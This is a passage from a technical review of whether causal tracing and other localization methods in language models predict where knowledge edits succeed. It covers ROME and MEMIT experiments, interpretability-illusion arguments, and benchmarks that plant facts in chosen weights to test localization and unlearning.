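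In Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, tracing accounted for about 9% of the variation that the layer left unexplained, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3. That relation is modest but not negligible, and "3 points" makes it sound smaller than it is. For rewrite scores in the other four tasks, the same calculation never gives much more than 2%.

The ceiling therefore explains why the contrast between 0.947 and 0.016 is so extreme, but not why tracing failed to predict the scores that had room to vary. Measurement noise could explain part of that failure. CounterFact has only two paraphrases per fact, each preceded by unrelated text, so a paraphrase score partly depends on how that text affects the model. Tracing results vary too. When Benz and colleagues reworded a prompt, the peak moved by several layers. Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation, so the true relation between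 a fact's site and the best place to edit it might be stronger than these figures suggest, although the noisy tracing results still don't help an editor choose that place.

### Averages and single facts

Two claims about tracing are easy to confuse. One is that layers with large effects on average are good layers to edit on average. The other is that a particular fact is easier to edit where its own effects are large. These invented numbers for two facts show how the first can be true and the second false:

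| | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, Space Needle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, Eiffel Tower | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Edit score, either fact | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Across layers, the average tracing effect rises and falls with the edit score, so choosing one layer for all facts by the highest average correctly gives layer 15. The Space Needle's own trace is strongest at layer 5, where the edit works less well. At any given layer, the two facts have different tracing effects but the same edit score, so once the layer is known, a fact's trace doesn't help predict how well the edit will work.

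Meng and colleagues compared averages and found that edits generalized best near the traced peak. The later experiment by Hase and colleagues doesn't contradict this. Their regressions treat each layer as its own category, so if tracing is good at finding the best layer on average, that predictive power is attributed to the layer variable. The regressions therefore test whether tracing a particular fact helps predict how well an edit to that fact will work, once the layer is accounted for. They conclude more broadly in the abstract that tracing gives no insight into which MLP layer would be best to edit.

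Their advice is to ignore a fact's trace and always edit an early or middle layer. Tracing could be defended on the grounds that averaged traces first pointed to those layers, but an editor can also find a good layer by trying several, which requires less theory.

The best layer to edit also depends on what the editor wants to preserve. Hase and colleagues measured whether editing one property of a subject damages what the model outputs about that subject in general. Before each edit, they had the model continue "[subject] is a" five times, and afterwards they measured how much worse it predicted those texts. Later layers tended to do better than earlier ones on this score, mostly the reverse of the trend for the other scores. Including it in the overall score shrank the differences between layers and moved the best layers somewhat towards the middle.

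Tracing has been better at predicting which token to edit. It identified the subject's last token, and ROME works better when it edits there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues consider this a real contribution, but add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. Park and Jo found the same pattern in two masked diffusion models, where editing worked best at the subject's last token and much worse after the subject.

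### How an edit in one layer can override another

It may seem strange that an edit can succeed in a layer that had nothing to do with the old answer. A small model shows how easily it can happen. Suppose three MLP layers each add two numbers to the Space Needle's vector, a push towards "Seattle" and a push towards "Paris". The later parts of the network read only the totals and output the city with the larger one. Only layer 2 supplies the old answer:

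| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | Seattle |
| Edit at layer 1 | (−4, 4) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | Paris |
| Edit at layer 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | Paris |
| Edit at layer 3 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (0, 4) | Paris |

Suppose also that noise on the subject reduces every layer's output to zero. Restoring layer 2 then brings back the whole answer, and restoring layer 1 or 3 brings back none of it, so tracing finds the site perfectly. Yet editing works equally well at all three layers. The change is also the same size at each layer, because every edit has to add (−4, 4) to the total. If a real network worked like this, a stricter score that penalized large changes wouldn't reveal the site either, and a ceiling effect wouldn't explain the lack of correlation.

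The table also helps explain the Fact Erasure result. Hase and colleagues erased facts using methods that search for any change that lowers the answer's probability. Adding (−4, 0) at layer 3 does that without changing layer 2, which produces the answer. The site would matter if the editor could only set a layer's output to zero, because doing so removes "Seattle" at layer 2 and has no effect at the other two layers.

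Hase and colleagues suggest essentially this explanation. They propose that an edit to one layer can override information that built up over five or ten others, and summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In the example, any of the three layers could store the city, and layer 2 happens to do so.

They offer this as a hypothesis, though it fits a little awkwardly with how real transformers work. Each layer computes its output from what earlier layers have written, so where information enters should matter. They cite research showing that swapping layers at random badly damages a model, whereas Meng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from research on reordering layers. In the example, layer 2 might respond to a changed vector by adding more "Seattle", or none at all. Attention might also read the totals before layer 3 has added anything,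 and then every edit at layer 3 would fail. The choice of layer would then matter in the same way for every fact, regardless of where that fact was traced, which is close to what the experiment found.

Hochman and colleagues propose instead that the model builds an answer over several layers, so there was no single place for tracing to find. The example can also fit this explanation. If the three layers supplied (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0), the total would still be (4, 0), every layer would have some tracing effect, and adding (−4, 4) at any one of them would still produce "Paris".

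Both explanations predict that editing works in many places, but they make different predictions about facts whose tracing effects are confined to a few layers. If tracing fails only because most facts are spread out, it should better predict where edits succeed for these facts. Hase and colleagues ran this test because they too suspected that facts might be so spread out that an editor always hits part of one. For the 74 facts with concentrated effects, the choice of layer to edit explained 92.7% of the variation in ROME's rewrite scores, and tracing again added only 0.2 percentage points. Across all tasks and methods, the most that tracing added for this group was 3.2 points, the same as for the full set.

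This favours overriding as at least part of the explanation, but the test is rather weak. It uses only 74 facts and, for ROME, the same rewrite scores, which are mostly near their maximum. The two accounts are also compatible, because a fact can be spread over several layers even if a single edit can outweigh them all.

### Newer comparisons

Researchers have since compared localization with editing in several other kinds of model. Most compared averages, so their results can support or weaken only the first of the two claims.

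Park and Jo slid a four-layer window through two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, edited at each position with a version of MEMIT, and recorded how often the model gave the new answer. Across windows, the rank correlation between editing success and tracing effect was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early and middle layers, but editing kept working over a much wider range, which is the pattern overriding would produce.

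Both numbers compare overall curves rather than single facts, because Park and Jo traced one collection of facts and edited another. The curves again used overlapping windows. The correlation also isn't a good guide to which layers to edit, since layers 4–7 were the best window in both models. Park and Jo concluded that they should choose edit layers by direct measurement rather than from the traces.

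They also tested three smaller or related diffusion models on 100 facts each. In LLaDA-1.5, edits produced the new answer in 89–95% of cases at all five layer windows they tried, so success on the edited prompt again varied little between layers. Success on paraphrases varied more, from 48% to 59%. In the smallest model, DiffuGPT-m, tracing found the strongest effect at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded less often there (62%) than at the last token (91%).

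Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, reached the more favourable conclusion that layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. They read CounterFact prompts aloud with a synthetic voice, played them to Qwen2-Audio, and added noise to the part of the recording that contained the subject. They traced both the model's audio encoder and the language model that takes the encoder's output, then edited the three layers with the largest effects. They measured success as the average over the edited prompt, paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

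There is reasonable evidence that tracing predicts which word to edit. In the audio encoder, the subject's first word had a larger tracing effect than its last word, and edits based on the first word scored 71.7 to 73.3 out of 100, against 68.5 to 71.1 for the last. The evidence that tracing predicts which layer to edit is thin. Chung and colleagues report rankings with three layers each for four combinations of model part and word. The top-ranked layer scored best in two of the rankings and worst in the other two. For the last word in the language model, the top-ranked layer scored 56.5 and the third-ranked layer scored 63.9.

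Ranking three layers that all have strong tracing effects is a weak test of whether tracing predicts where an edit succeeds. The three audio layers are adjacent (27 to 29), and the experimenters restored nine layers at a time, so the layers' tracing effects come from almost the same interventions. To show that tracing helps, an experiment would also have to edit layers with weak effects. The scores are also averages, and more than half of the 500 facts in the editing set were added at random, without requiring that the model already knew them.

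Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared editing the layers picked out by causal tracing with editing the last three layers. They edited models that answer questions about images, using a trained network that turns an example of the desired answer into a weight change. The model answered 75.0% of logically related questions correctly after edits to the traced layers, compared with 70.9% after edits to the last three. But edits to the traced layers were less successful at leaving answers to unrelated questions about the same image unchanged, at 17.4% compared with 19.8%.

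How much of the gain comes from tracing is unclear. The comparison includes no middle layers that tracing had *not* picked out, so the benefit might come from editing anywhere but the top. The figures are also questionable, because they are captioned as results for Gemma 3, but the row for the last three layers repeats results that the paper gives elsewhere for a different model, InternVL3.5.

Gu and colleagues focus more on choosing layers separately for each edit. Causal tracing took over nine minutes per example, so they devised a faster method, which measures how much each MLP layer in the upper half of the network raises the probability of the desired answer. Choosing layers this way raised the score on related questions by a further 1.2 points, to 76.3%. Because the desired answer is the *new* one, the method finds layers that already push the model towards the correction. These need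 not be the layers that hold the mistake, so the gain doesn't necessarily show that localizing each fact helps.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to looking at single facts, though it doesn't compare tracing with edit success. It examines why an edit made in English often fails when someone asks the question in another language. Part of the reason is that the vector ROME would need to add for, say, Hindi points largely in a different direction from the one it adds for English. To check that they hadn't just edited at a bad layer, Verma and colleagues found which of seven layers made this mismatch smallest for each of 82 facts in each language.

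The best layer varied widely. For Hindi it ranged from layer 4 to layer 24, and no layer was best for more than 27 of the 82 facts. If the best layer for editing varies this much too, a method that could predict it would be useful. But choosing the layer separately for each fact only reduced the mismatch from 0.86–0.93, depending on the language, to 0.77–0.80, and it required information that an English-only editor wouldn't have. Some of the variation must be chance, since the smallest of seven noisy measurements will often fall at different layers for different facts.

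A small mismatch doesn't guarantee a successful edit. The mismatch is the main part of the total gap between the change an English edit delivers and the change the other language needs. That gap correlated only weakly with how much worse English edits performed than edits made in that language (rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.22). Verma and colleagues chose which layers to edit by trying several. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 model, the best of nine candidates for ROME was layer 32, far from the early site that tracing usually finds.

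### Whether tracing and editing answer different questions

Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact while it processes a prompt. Editing experiments show where changing the weights is most effective. These are different questions, so a good answer to one may be useless for the other.

That reading fits the small example with three layers, but it could be used to explain away every failed prediction as a difference between the questions, and then no result could count against either method. It can still be tested, because it implies that the link should grow stronger as the editing task becomes more like tracing. The Fact Forcing results partly support this. The link was strongest there, but only with fine-tuning, and most of the variation remained unexplained even though the input and target were the same as in tracing.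 Hase and colleagues accept that there must be deeper reasons for the weak link.

One likely reason is that tracing can insert only the activation that the model computed in the clean run, while an edit can make the layer produce whatever output reduces the optimization's loss. At a layer where the clean activation has little information about the university in Madrid, tracing has almost no effect, but fine-tuning may still change the weights so that the layer's output makes "Spain" much more likely.

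An experimenter could cap the size of each edit so tightly that most edits fail at most layers, and score the edits on paraphrases. It would count against Hase and colleagues' reading if a fact then tended to need a smaller change at the layers where its own tracing effect was large, even after allowing for how easy each layer is to edit on average. The question of where tracing locates a fact would then be closely related to the question of where to edit it. The fine-tuning experiments already capped how far each weight could move, but Hase and colleagues had tuned the cap so that most edits would succeed.

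Deletion would be another good test, because an edit that only sets existing weights to zero can't override one layer by writing in another. If traces predicted where such deletions remove the answer for a single fact and leave other facts intact, tracing would be informative about storage. Its failure so far to predict where edits succeed would then be due to editing methods that can write an answer almost anywhere.

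## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact was stored

If an editor can write a new answer into almost any layer, success at one layer says little about where the old answer was. Researchers often argue from an edit to a location all the same. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe this pattern of reasoning as a common template in interpretability research. Applied to the Space Needle, it runs:

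1. A method such as causal tracing picks out a place in the model.
2. Changing that place makes the model put the Space Needle in Paris.
3. Therefore, the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle was located in that place.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. The argument needs a further premise, that the change would probably have failed, or worked less well, if the fact had been somewhere else. Write *S* for a successful edit and *L* for the fact's being located at the edited place. Then

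$$\frac{P(L\mid S)}{P(\text{not }L\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid L)}{P(S\mid \text{not }L)} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not }L)}$$

Suppose that edits succeed 99% of the time where the fact is stored and 96% of the time elsewhere. ROME's average scores were about this close at most of the layers that Hase and colleagues tested. A researcher who was 50% confident that the fact was stored at the edited site should then be 50.8% confident after the edit succeeds. If edits elsewhere succeeded only 10% of the time, the researcher should be 91% confident. Repairing the argument therefore means making the same edit in other places and seeing how often it works.

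### The best edit at randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch made this comparison for truthfulness. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, each with several true and several false answers. Inference-time intervention, an earlier technique, makes a model more truthful on such questions by changing the outputs of a few attention heads. In Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each, the technique trains a probe on every head to tell true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the technique adds a fixed vector to the output of each selected head. This vector points from the head's average activation for false answers towards its average for true ones.

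Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. They multiplied the truthfulness score by the informativeness score so that a model couldn't do well just by being evasive. The selected heads did far better than the random sets (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect. A researcher who stopped there could easily have concluded that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

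But the technique computes its vectors from the same activations as the probes. At a head where the probe does badly, the vector may be mostly noise, so the random heads may have failed only because they received poor edits. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They paired true answers with false ones and trained the edit to raise the probability of the true answer relative to the false one, up to a set margin. The edited layer computes

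$$r' = r + Wo + (a\cdot o)\,Wb$$

where *r* is the running sum before the layer, *o* contains the outputs of its 32 heads, and *W* turns them into what attention adds to the sum. Training sets the vectors *a* and *b*, but the entries of *b* stay at zero for every head outside the chosen set. One can describe the result as a change to activations, in which *o* becomes $o + (a\cdot o)\,b$, or as a rank-one change to the weights, in which *W* becomes $W + Wb\,a^T$.

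With these better edits, the difference between selected and random heads mostly disappeared:

| Where the edit acts | Fixed vector | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads selected by probes | More truthful answers | About as good as training all heads |
| 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the selected heads |
| One random head | Not tested | 5 of 24 as good as training all heads |

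None of the five successful single heads had a very accurate probe. If the 24 heads are typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would each be enough alone, though the sample is so small that the real number could be half or twice that. Truthfulness can't be located exclusively in each of 200 heads.

The single-head result is a little weaker than it sounds. Wang and Veitch describe restricting *b*, but not *a*, to the chosen head, so the edit changes only that head's output, but its strength can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The choice of head also matters, because 19 of the 24 heads did not match the full training, even if probe accuracy doesn't identify the ones that did.

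### From truthfulness to facts

A single case in which both premises hold and the conclusion fails shows that the argument is invalid, whatever behaviour was edited. It doesn't show that random places work equally well for editing *facts*, since truthfulness may be unusually easy to edit. Alpaca presumably has much of the information it needs already, so an edit may only have to make it less likely to repeat popular misconceptions, and changes to many parts of the model could plausibly do that. An edit that makes a model say the Space Needle is in Paris, by contrast, has to change what it says about one subject without affecting the others.

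The scores differ too. Wang and Veitch mainly judged answers the model wrote itself, whereas most scores for fact editing compare the probabilities of given answers. When they compared the probabilities of TruthfulQA's ready-made answers instead, the heads selected by probes kept a slight advantage, even with trained edits. So location still mattered a little on the measure closest to those used for facts.

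Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tried random locations on something more like facts. They used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and tried to make two models unlearn 10% of them while keeping the rest. Three localization methods ranked the value vectors in the MLP layers by their relevance to the unwanted material, and the experimenters trained only the top 10%. For comparison, they trained 10% of the value vectors chosen at random. The score is higher if a model loses the unwanted answers while keeping the others:

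| Value vectors trained | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Picked by Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Picked by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Picked by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

The differences in Llama are mostly small, but no method beat the random choice in either model. This doesn't prove that the methods picked the wrong places, because unlearning can work no better where the knowledge is held than elsewhere. Lee and colleagues found this when they confined the original learning to value vectors they had chosen, then compared unlearning at those vectors with unlearning at others.

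### Edits that work through an inactive path

An edit can also succeed at a place that normally plays no part in the behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that an intervention needs activity that differs between the relevant cases and a way to change the output, but these can come from unrelated parts of a layer.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. From an input *x* it computes three hidden activations, and from those an output *y*:

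$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output. $h_1$ also records the number but has no effect on the output. $h_2$ is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and replaces part of its activity with what the input 5 would have produced. Replacing $h_3$ changes the output to 5. Replacing the activity along a direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally has the same effect. It changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second intervention leaves $h_3$, the activation that carries the signal, unchanged. It uses the difference between 1 and 5 in $h_1$ to change the output through $h_2$, which is never active in normal use.

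MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each one turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer to change the answer in sentences that end with either "John" or "Mary", although earlier research had found that this layer contributed little to the task. Patching along the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name on average, though it reversed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. Patching all of the layer's hidden activations slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so what the layer learned in training can't be necessary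 for such an effect.

Rank-one edits can work in much the same way. ROME adds a term $pq^T$ to an MLP layer's output matrix *W*, so the layer's output gains $(q\cdot x)\,p$, where *x* is the hidden activity, *q* responds to the subject and *p* pushes the model towards the new answer. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction *v* in GPT-2 XL that would have nearly the same effect as a ROME edit without changing the weights. Their intervention replaces *x* with $x - (v\cdot x)\,v$, which adds $-(v\cdot x)\,Wv$ to the output. One part of *v* makes this addition point towards the new answer. The other part lies in dimensions that *W* maps to zero, so they could choose it freely to make *v* respond to the subject as *q* does.

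In layers 20–35 the two interventions were very similar. When the experimenters removed the part of *v* that *W* ignores, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. A ROME edit can therefore succeed by connecting information about the subject that is present but unused in a layer to a new output. Makelov and colleagues explain ROME's success in layers that supposedly don't hold the fact this way. They tested only the edited prompt, and the close match was in layers above the ones ROME usually edits in this model. However, those higher layers are also where ROME's success most needs explaining. They don't consider the use of an inactive path a flaw in the edit, since editing is meant to change the model, but it is a mistake to infer from the edit's success that the fact was already there.

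Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and call such effects facts about how networks represent things. They also show that a good direction can fail the test of removing its ineffective part. In the copying network, raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the direction of $h_3$ has an ineffective part. By their calculation, removing that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

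Their figure depends on leaving the remainder of the direction at its reduced length. If the experimenter rescales it to unit length, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then gives 5 as well, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the good direction's result. The test is no use in this network with or without rescaling, because the output is a single number and the same line remains whichever direction one starts from. It can be more informative in a real layer with hundreds of outputs, but it shouldn't be the only evidence.

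Wu and colleagues also object that Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction for factual recall to a single pair of facts, so each direction may only produce the answer it was fitted to. This is a good reason not to treat such a direction as the model's own representation of where things are. The same objection applies to a single ROME edit, which the program fits to one new answer.

### What a fair comparison would require

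An edit is better evidence of location if it carries over to new tests, spares other facts and works better than edits of the same size elsewhere in the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, come closest to showing this. They fine-tuned three language models to change which sport the models associate with certain athletes. One set of edits changed the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at reading an athlete's sport rose rapidly, which they take to be the layers that look up the fact. Other edits changed the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing or at random, and another set changed the whole model.

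On multiple-choice questions, a format the fine-tuning hadn't used, models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport more often than models edited elsewhere, with an advantage of over 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at causally traced places recovered up to 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers.

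These results are evidence that the lookup layers matter, because the comparison controlled for the number of weights and the tests went beyond the edited prompt. They support a claim about a stage of processing that many athletes share, not about where the model keeps one athlete's sport. The advantage of editing these layers also varied, and when the experimenters edited the model to treat every player of one sport as a golfer, edits in most places worked about equally well.

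For the Space Needle, a stricter comparison could go as follows:

1. Pick a place by a method that doesn't involve editing, and fix the choice in advance.
2. Draw *n* other places of the same kind and size, some of them at a similar depth.
3. Search for the best edit at every place, with the same objective, the same amount of tuning and the same limit on the size of the change.
4. Score the edits on prompts that played no part in the search, including synonyms, converses and other facts about the tower.
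5. Count the *k* other places that do at least as well as the picked one.

If the picked place is no better than the others, the chance that it ranks this high is at most about

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+n}$$

Suppose a method picked one attention head for truthfulness, and editing it worked exactly as well as training all the heads. Wang and Veitch's 24 random heads would then give *k* = 5 and *p* = 6/25 = 0.24, which is hardly evidence. Without the limit on the size of the change, nearly every place may reach the maximum score.

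Even with a low *p*, the picked place might simply be the easiest one to write *any* fact into. An experimenter can check this by swapping places between facts. Suppose a method picks layer 8 for the Space Needle and layer 20 for the Colosseum. If those picks are specific to each fact, each edit should work better at its own fact's layer than at the other. If one layer is simply easier to write to, both edits should tend to work better there. Hase and colleagues' fact-by-fact comparison was in effect a large version of this check, and causal tracing did badly on it.

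### Circuit-Diff

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edit a fact first and then look for the parts of the model's computation that changed, which reverses the usual order. They use Gemma-2-2B, and in their main example they change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome with MEMIT, which edits MLP layers 3 through 10.

To see what changed, Friedman and Song use a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the MLP layers using about 426,000 features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, it produces a graph of the active features and how much each contributes to later features and to the answer. They compute this graph before and after the edit, with the same transcoder. Features that disappear after the edit may have contributed to the old answer, and any that appear may contribute to the new one.

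Without a filter, the method flags far too many features. Across 500 edits, newly appeared features made up 94.4% of the graph, and disappeared ones 27.2%. Friedman and Song therefore measure how much features change on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, and keep only features whose change exceeds nearly all of those changes. This cuts the shares to 14.0% and 3.2%.

The remaining features often make sense to a human reader. After the move to Rome, the model lost a feature that responds to text about the Louvre and gained ones for Caesar's legions and for Romulus and Remus. Friedman and Song also changed the selected features directly in the unedited model, on 24 edits, and compared them with equally large sets chosen at random, by activation, or by influence on the answer. With the top 5% of features and no filter, their selection raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90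 for the most influential features. Without the filter, the two sets suppressed the old answer about equally (42.4 and 41.3), but with it, the most influential features suppressed the old answer more (35.3, against 24.8 for their selection).

These controls make it unlikely that the flagged features are an arbitrary selection or only the model's general reaction to being edited. But the method's advantage is clearest for the new answer, which the experimenters inserted. Only the old answer could show where the model kept the fact, and for that answer, ranking features by influence works as well or better.

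The positions of the features are also hard to interpret. In the Eiffel Tower example, many new features appeared in layers 7–10 at the subject's last token, which Friedman and Song describe as "exactly where MEMIT writes". The features that disappeared were mostly in layers 15–25 at the end of the prompt, above every layer the edit had changed. They probably disappeared because the model was no longer about to output "Paris", which would happen wherever the fact had been stored. Features about ancient Rome might likewise become active whenever the model's internal state represents Rome, including when a prompt mentions the city.

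Friedman and Song partly address this by counting how often a feature recurs. One uninterpretable feature in layer 7 was among the top results for 12 of 25 edits, so they suggest discounting it as a trace of the editing method. Discounting recurring features can't remove traces specific to one edit. A stronger control, which their comparisons leave out, would make the same change to the Eiffel Tower fact at other layers, with equal success, and compare the graphs again. If the new features changed position with the edited layers, their position would reflect the experimenters' choice of layers.

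Friedman and Song use a transcoder trained on the unedited model, which adds some uncertainty. Its replacement score, which measures how much of the computation its features account for, typically fell by about 0.3 on the edited prompts. Friedman and Song warn that a localization can be wrong and still look convincing, and that the method finds "movement in an approximation".

Checking the flagged features against another localization method wouldn't be enough. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that such a check is circular, because it measures only whether the two methods agree, and neither has an independent reference. To get such a reference, researchers need a model in which they already know which weights hold the fact.

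## Tests in models trained to keep facts in chosen weights

Ordinary training updates all the weights and leaves no record of where a fact went, so two localization methods can agree and both be wrong. But a researcher can choose the location before training by letting texts that contain a fact update only certain weights.

### Planting a sentence and deleting a passage

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, trained models to memorize 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had previously learned only from older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, randomly picked 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors in its MLP layers, and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. Each value vector belongs to one neuron, so they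 could then count how many of the chosen neurons each of five localization methods identified.

All five methods did far better than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, a technique borrowed from network pruning, the removal of parts a network can do without. When 0.1% of the neurons were correct and the method could pick 0.5%, it found over 80% of the correct ones in three of the four models, whereas random picks would find about 0.5% of them. Because the method picks five times as many neurons as there are correct ones, only about one pick in six is right when it finds 80% of the correct neurons.

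This injection benchmark has a companion for passages that models memorized in ordinary training, where nobody knows the location. For this deletion benchmark, Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that a method named for one passage. They then measured how well the model could still reproduce that passage and the other memorized ones. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons:

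| Method | GPT-2 XL: target | GPT-2 XL: others | Pythia 6.9B: target | Pythia 6.9B: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming (also from pruning) | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| The search for knowledge neurons | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Most active neurons | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The two benchmarks rank the methods in a similar order, which is some evidence that methods that succeed with planted sentences also succeed with natural ones.

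Switching off the neurons for one postal address in GPT-2 XL also harmed the model's memory of other addresses, and there was similar damage among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method is imprecise, or the model uses the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could find neurons used for only one. The injection benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because each copy of the model has only one planted sentence.

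Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the neurons they trained may contribute nothing to the sentence. All the methods found a larger share of the trained neurons when 0.1% of neurons were trained than when 1% were, as would be expected if some of the 1% contributed nothing. The benchmark also tests only one exact string of words, so it doesn't show whether a fact would have the same location in another wording.

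### Invented people in six sets of weights

*LACUNA* plants facts in chosen weights on a larger scale and uses them to evaluate unlearning methods. The researchers divided 1,200 invented people from a collection of synthetic profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. All weights were eligible except those in the starting vectors, the normalization layers and the last two layers. When a training text was about someone in a group, the program computed the usual update but applied it only to that group's weights.

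The researchers continued training two open OLMo models this way, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The training data had 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. Training on another 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text could update every weight. The models did about as well on general tests after this training as before it.

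A group's 5% consists of single weights scattered over the network. With 1% or 2%, the models memorized too little to be useful. The more likely reason seems to be that such a small scattered set is hard to train. Lack of room is unlikely, because at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, 1% of the smaller model could hold well over ten million bits, and the details of 200 people probably come to less than one million.

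After training the model further to answer questions, the researchers kept only people whose details it gave correctly. For each of four details (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence), they had 100 people for the model to forget and 100 for it to remember. Those to forget came from three groups and those to remember from the other three, so the details of the two sets had been planted in different weights.

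To measure precision, the researchers gave every weight a score *s* for how much an unlearning method had changed it, or how far the method had reversed the change that planted the facts. They then calculated

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}})$$

which is the chance that a random weight from the three forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, with ties counting as half. A perfectly precise method would get 1, and a method whose changes had nothing to do with the location would get 0.5. The researchers tried several scores and reported the most favourable one for each method.

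They tested three current methods. AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME that edits MLP layers, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers unlikely. They compared these with an "oracle", a simple method that knows which weights belong to the forget groups and may change only those. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

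| Method | Precision | Tokens still right, people to forget | Tokens still right, people to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

Across both models and all four details, the three current methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516 for precision. Some still did well when judged by the model's answers. In the larger model, MemFlex matched the oracle on both measures for email addresses, but it left almost no probability on the answers it was supposed to preserve. SimNPO also removed the targeted answers well there, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5.

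The oracle has high precision by design because it can't change any other weights. AlphaEdit has low precision because editing methods of its kind change nearly every weight in a matrix, while the planted facts occupy only a random scattering of those weights. There is therefore no right matrix for it to find. In preliminary runs, the models memorized about equally well when a group's 5% consisted of whole neurons and attention heads. Such models would be a fairer test of methods that work on whole components.

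### What the mask settles

The mask establishes which weights the texts about a person could change. Whether that is the fact's location is a further question, because the answer also depends on weights outside the mask. Suppose that the model's score for a person's phone number is

$$s = ab + c$$

with *a* = 0, *b* = 2 and *c* = 0 at first. The texts about this person may change only *a*, and training raises it to 3, so the score becomes 6. An unlearning method could bring the score back to 0 by setting *a* to 0, by setting *b* to 0, or by setting *c* to −6. Only the change to *a* would count as precise, although the answer needs *b* just as much.

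In a real model, *b* could stand for the weights that recognize the person's name, or for those that turn a retrieved detail into an answer. In *LACUNA*, the last two layers are an obvious example of the second kind, because they lie outside every mask and the researchers trained them to answer questions about personal details. Training on ordinary text also kept changing all the weights during the planting. That text contained nothing about the invented people, but training on it could still adjust the rest of the network to what the masked weights were doing.

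The test therefore shows where a fact is "stored" in a historical sense, meaning which weights training changed when the model learned it. The model needs to retain more than those changes to produce the answer. The test also doesn't establish that the masked weights work as a key and value for one person, since each mask is shared by about 200 people and contains tens of millions of weights even in the smaller model.

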